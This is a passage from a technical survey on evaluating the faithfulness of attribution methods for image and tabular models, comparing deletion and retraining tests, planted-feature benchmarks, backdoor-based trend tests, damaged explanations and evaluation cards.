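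Hooker and colleagues are more worried about distribution shift, so they retrain the model. Cai and colleagues agree that the model must adapt, but object that ROAR requires a map to highlight every feature useful for the task, including those the model never learned to use. They prefer to check whether the top-ranked features influenced the model's decisions, by keeping those pixels and removing the rest.

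Hsieh and colleagues use small attacks instead of removing features. For a linear model, though, these attacks rank the features by their weights, whatever the input. In the example above, the input (2, 0, 0) also has a score of 6, and the smallest changes are again 2, 6 and 3, even though the whole score now comes from a.

Deletion and attack tests also each favor a particular explanation by construction. In the three-feature example, deletion with a fill of 0 favors the drops (0, 4, 2), and the attack favors the gradient (3, 1, 2). Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. They show that a sensitivity test with a suitably chosen perturbation can reproduce SHAP or LIME exactly and give that method a perfect score. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) call faithfulness criteria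 potentially circular and doubt that they can replace tests with a known correct answer.

### Planted features

Researchers can know which explanation is correct by deciding in advance what the network will learn. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) does this with small black images that can contain a white letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. A rule determines the label. The two simple rules use only one object, and the five complex rules use several. For example, the large box may decide the label when the small box is present, and the letter may decide it when the small box is absent.

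The researchers trained a network for each rule and checked that it classified new images almost perfectly for every combination of objects. By generating images that differed in only one object, they could confirm that the network was following the rule. A map passes if more than half of its total score falls on the objects the rule uses.

With simple rules, most of the ten methods passed on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop did not. With complex rules, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely passed on average. A variant of LRP was the only method to pass for every combination of objects under a complex rule, and it did so only once. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps.

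The plain gradient does well on attack scores, so its failure is a reason not to treat those scores as a general measure of what a network relied on. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because Integrated Gradients has an advantage that the plain gradient lacks. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, so only the white objects can get nonzero scores.

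The answer key also depends on a choice about which pixels to mark. Under one rule, an image with a small box and no large box is labeled 0. The absence of the large box matters as much as the presence of the small one, but the key marks only the small box because an absent object has no pixels to mark.

Clark and colleagues planted T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in images with three kinds of background: independent noise, smoothed noise and ImageNet photographs. In the problem that is hardest to explain with single features, every image contains both shapes, each either added to or subtracted from the background. The class depends on whether the two shapes have the same sign, so it cannot be determined from either shape alone. The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network.

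No method was best in every case. On smoothed noise, a simple edge filter that ignores the network beat nearly all the methods in two of the four problems. Networks with similar accuracy also produced maps of very different quality.

Smoothed noise is difficult because neighbouring pixels share noise. A network can use a pixel beside the shape to estimate the noise on top of the shape, and subtract it. Clark and colleagues call such a pixel a suppressor. By itself, it has no statistical relationship to the class, so they count any importance an explanation method assigns to it as a mistake.

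The same issue came up in ROAR's 16-feature test, where the original model used suppressors, features that only helped it cancel noise. Clark and colleagues' answer key describes the data, while Kim and colleagues' key describes a network whose behaviour they checked. Clark and colleagues reply that people often expect an explanation to identify features that are truly related to the outcome. A doctor looking for signs of disease may well want that, but an engineer debugging the network also needs to know about the suppressors.

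A planted answer can be part of an object. *ConEx* (2026) uses FunnyBirds, a benchmark that makes controlled changes to a bird's beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail to measure how much each part matters to the network. The paper tests five methods on 500 images and scores whether their maps cover all the important parts, cover only those parts, and distinguish between classes. Because the changes measure the importance of whole parts, the scores don't show which pixels within a part mattered.

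### Do planted features resemble natural ones?

Letters and boxes are much simpler than the features of ordinary photographs, so a method could fail on them and still work in practice. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may be too strict and could lead people to reject a useful method. In the problem where shapes move and rotate, they had to make the shapes very conspicuous before the networks could learn the task, and the conspicuous shapes probably also helped the edge filter.

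Kim and colleagues reply that methods should succeed in a simple setting before a harder one. To test whether the artificial background had caused the failures, they replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums. The worst-case results got worse, and all methods were far from passing even with simple rules. They conclude that results on the artificial images are roughly an upper limit on how well the methods would do on more realistic ones.

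This is a good reply to the claim that the black background made the test unfairly hard. It is less convincing as a general upper limit, because the label still depended on letters and boxes. A natural object has many parts and textures that a network can use, and a method might find those more easily than a small box. But if a method can't identify one relevant box, people need other evidence before trusting it on photographs.

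### Trend tests

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* plants a cue in more ordinary images. It begins with a problem in the usual masking tests. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, for most attribution methods, removing random pixels lowered the network's confidence more than removing the top-ranked pixels. On CIFAR-10, a detector for unusual images flagged 10% of the original test images, 64% of those with the top-ranked pixels removed, and 99.99% of those that showed only the top-ranked pixels on a black background.

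Two of its three trend tests use a backdoor, a small white square that makes the network predict a chosen class. In the first test, the researchers save copies of the network while it learns the backdoor. As its confidence in the chosen class rises, the top tenth of the map's pixels should cover more of the square. The score is the correlation between confidence and coverage. The second test keeps the network fixed and reveals the square gradually, from 10% to 100%. The third checks whether the maps change quickly while the training loss does, and settle when the loss settles.

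On CIFAR-10, the average correlation over the three tests was 0.71 for both occlusion and the combination of Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared. Integrated Gradients alone scored 0.62. Other backdoor patterns gave similar results.

These scores don't show how well a map locates the square. A map whose coverage rises from one pixel to four can have the same correlation as one whose coverage rises from two to 16. The third test could also favour a map that settles on the wrong pixels. In the examples illustrating the method, the plain gradient scored 0.979 on the first test and −0.880 on the second, so the trend tests can also give conflicting results.

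### Theory as an answer key

Cai and colleagues (2026) use no planted answers in their benchmark. They judge their tests partly by whether the results match what theory predicts about attribution methods. Their fastest version keeps the top-ranked pixels and retrains only the network's last layer. This leaves most of the original model unchanged, which partly answers the main objection to retraining. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

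A companion test removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores. The table shows the area between the accuracy curves for the two tests, and a larger area is better. The last column is for a version of Integrated Gradients that adds noise along the path from the baseline.

| Network and images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Smoothed Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
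| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 | not tested |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 | not tested |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 | 30.07 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 | 30.05 |

Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to beat the gradient and SmoothGrad because it defines what counts as an absent feature. It did on the three convolutional networks, but on the transformer it was barely distinguishable from a random ranking.

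They suggest that Integrated Gradients is at fault. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, the output stays at 0 along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both features get a score of zero. But changing either feature alone from 1 to 0 would raise the output to 1. The smoothed version's success on the transformer is consistent with this explanation.

The explanation is plausible, but it shows why theory is a poor standard for judging a test. Cai and colleagues treat the result as support for the test when Integrated Gradients wins, but blame the method when it loses. Integrated Gradients may also have an advantage because the test uses the method's baseline as its fill.

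### Damaging an explanation on purpose

Researchers can also create a known order by damaging an explanation and checking whether a metric ranks the original above the damaged version. Zheng and colleagues did this by adding noise to image maps when they tested F-Fidelity. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compared six metrics on 13 tabular datasets with four types of model.

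The researchers turned each explanation into curves showing how much each value of a feature adds to the prediction. They then added noise scaled to each curve's variation, or shuffled the curve's values so they no longer matched the right feature values. The table shows how often each metric rated the original above the altered version, where 0.5 is chance. "Rebuilding predictions" is the researchers' own metric, which adds up the curves and measures how closely the total matches the model's output on new data.

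| Metric | Noise at half the variation | Noise at twice the variation | Shuffled | Average over all four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Rebuilding predictions | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 | 0.738 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
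| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 | 0.324 |

The damaged version usually scored better on sparseness and complexity, which aren't meant to measure faithfulness. Both metrics give better scores to explanations that concentrate importance in a few features, and noise can increase that concentration by chance.

Infidelity's failure is more serious because it is supposed to measure faithfulness. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the metric responds mainly to the size of the scores, which shuffling preserves. That would explain a result near 0.5, but not one well below it. Another possible cause is that infidelity, when computed with small random changes, rewards slopes, while these explanations give contributions.

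In the three-feature model, if the random changes are independent and equally large for each feature, infidelity is proportional to the squared distance between the map and the weights (3, 1, 2). The correct contributions, (0, 4, 2), have a squared distance of 18. Assigning the same three numbers to the wrong features, as (4, 0, 2), reduces it to 2. The study shuffled values within each feature instead, so the parallel isn't exact, but the example shows that a scrambled explanation can score better when the metric compares it with the weights rather than the contributions.

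Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Max-sensitivity detected the damage over 95% of the time because noise and shuffling make an explanation less stable, but it measures only stability. Selbæk and Hammer note that damaging the curves may favour some metrics over others. Their own metric was not significantly better or worse than faithfulness correlation.

### Models with equal predictions

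Rawal and colleagues object to both perturbation tests and fixed answer keys. One of the main uses of explanations is to choose between models in a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons. A good evaluation score should therefore reward explanations that reveal how the models differ. A fixed answer key, such as the outline of the object, instead rewards the same explanation for every model.

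This objection applies to the pointing game and, in part, to Clark and colleagues' planted shapes. It applies less to Kim and colleagues' work, because they checked what each network had learned and used a different answer key for each rule.

Another problem with perturbation tests is that two models can behave identically on real data but differently on the unnatural inputs that a test creates. Rawal and colleagues used an existing attack that exploits this. The attacked models base real decisions on race or gender but use a harmless "foil" feature on the inputs that SHAP or LIME generates, so the explanation hides the discrimination.

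They scored correct and misleading explanations for ten such models, using data about loans and crime. One perturbation score measures how much the output changes when the most important feature changes. It failed to rank the correct explanation first for three of the ten models. A companion score, which changes the unimportant features, failed for seven, giving the two scores a combined error rate of 50%.

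Rawal and colleagues' alternative, AXE, made no errors. For each example, it finds the other examples that are nearest on the features the explanation ranks highest, and uses them to predict the model's output. An explanation scores well if these predictions are usually right. AXE scored correct explanations between 0.955 and 1.000, and those naming a foil between 0.680 and 0.765. It doesn't need altered inputs, so the attack can't affect it in the same way.

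But AXE does not fully meet the demand to tell apart models with equal predictions. It scores an explanation using only the dataset and the model's predictions on it, so if two models make identical predictions, any given explanation gets the same score for both, however differently the models work. On the digit images with a corner mark that reveals the label, for example, AXE can't distinguish a perfectly accurate network that uses the mark from one that uses the digit. Telling them apart requires images in which the mark and the digit indicate different labels, and AXE avoids such unusual inputs.

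### Choosing a test by its use

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that researchers should expect several valid tests. A faithful explanation must be accurate, but a list of important features doesn't make a definite claim that could be true or false. It could mean that the prediction depends on these features, or that they are enough to support it. Researchers have to decide what the list means before they can test whether it is accurate.

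They write a test of an explanation $e$ for input $x$ as

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the model's score. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, $\ell$ rates the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the ratings, usually by averaging. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form, including insertion and infidelity, and show that the metrics differ in these three choices. Poolpol and colleagues point out another choice, whether the test tracks the class the model predicted or the correct class. For a misclassified scan, hiding the misleading region could lower one and raise the other.

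Shanklin and colleagues use loan refusals in the United States to illustrate how an explanation's intended use can narrow the options. Lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The official guidance gives two example methods. One compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses all applicants for the comparison. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and names the factors that account for most of the difference in score. The reference profile plays the same role as a fill value, and the law gives some guidance on choosing it.

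The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve, and these purposes could favour different rankings. If "yes" means refusal in the three-feature example and zeros are the reference profile, b contributed most to the refusal, but the smallest change that would get the applicant approved is to a. That assumes one unit of a is comparable to one unit of b, which is reasonable for pixels but often not for income and years of employment.

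The framework does not cover two of the main positions in the dispute over images. Shanklin and colleagues exclude ROAR because it changes the model. Robustness-S would not fit either, because its attack uses the model's responses to choose the altered input, which they don't allow. Their conclusion that the metrics share one standard of accuracy is therefore best supported for tests that mask or perturb the input of a fixed model. People who disagree about retraining may do so because they disagree about whether an explanation should describe one trained network or the task it learned.

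### Evaluation cards

In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) propose that every new metric come with a short, standard document. They reviewed eleven surveys and found that papers often introduce metrics without stating which property each one measures or where its results apply. Different papers also use the same name for different calculations.

On an evaluation card, researchers state the metric's target, its assumptions, the evidence for it and how it relates to other metrics. They also list known failures and explain how a method could score well without improving the property the metric is meant to measure.

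The example card is for deletion, which is meant to test faithfulness, specifically whether the marked features are necessary for the model's confidence. A method could score well without being faithful by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. Deletion can also fail when a model uses another copy of the same information. According to the card, deletion should take priority over insertion when the user needs to know which features are necessary, but it should never be used alone.

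Other metrics would need different warnings. Sarpong and Commey describe a score that checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and a baseline. Integrated Gradients passes this check by design. In the three-feature example, the correct contributions (0, 4, 2) add up to 6, but so does (6, 0, 0), which gives all the credit to a feature whose value is zero. Selbæk and Hammer warn of a similar problem in tests that rebuild predictions from the totals of SHAP scores. Invented individual scores would produce the same result as long as the totals stayed the same.

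The deletion card also shows that a card can introduce confusion. It describes gamed explanations as scoring high, and good explanations as scoring low when features are redundant, which implies that higher is better. But it cites the RISE version of deletion, in which lower is better. The template has no field for whether higher or lower scores are better, and adding one would be an easy improvement.

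Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that cards can't settle which properties an explanation should have. They suggest that conferences start using the cards in workshops and that reviewers check whether authors have filled in the important fields. Researchers who invent a metric may not know how to game it, so the card's section on gaming will probably need updates from people who try to game the metric.
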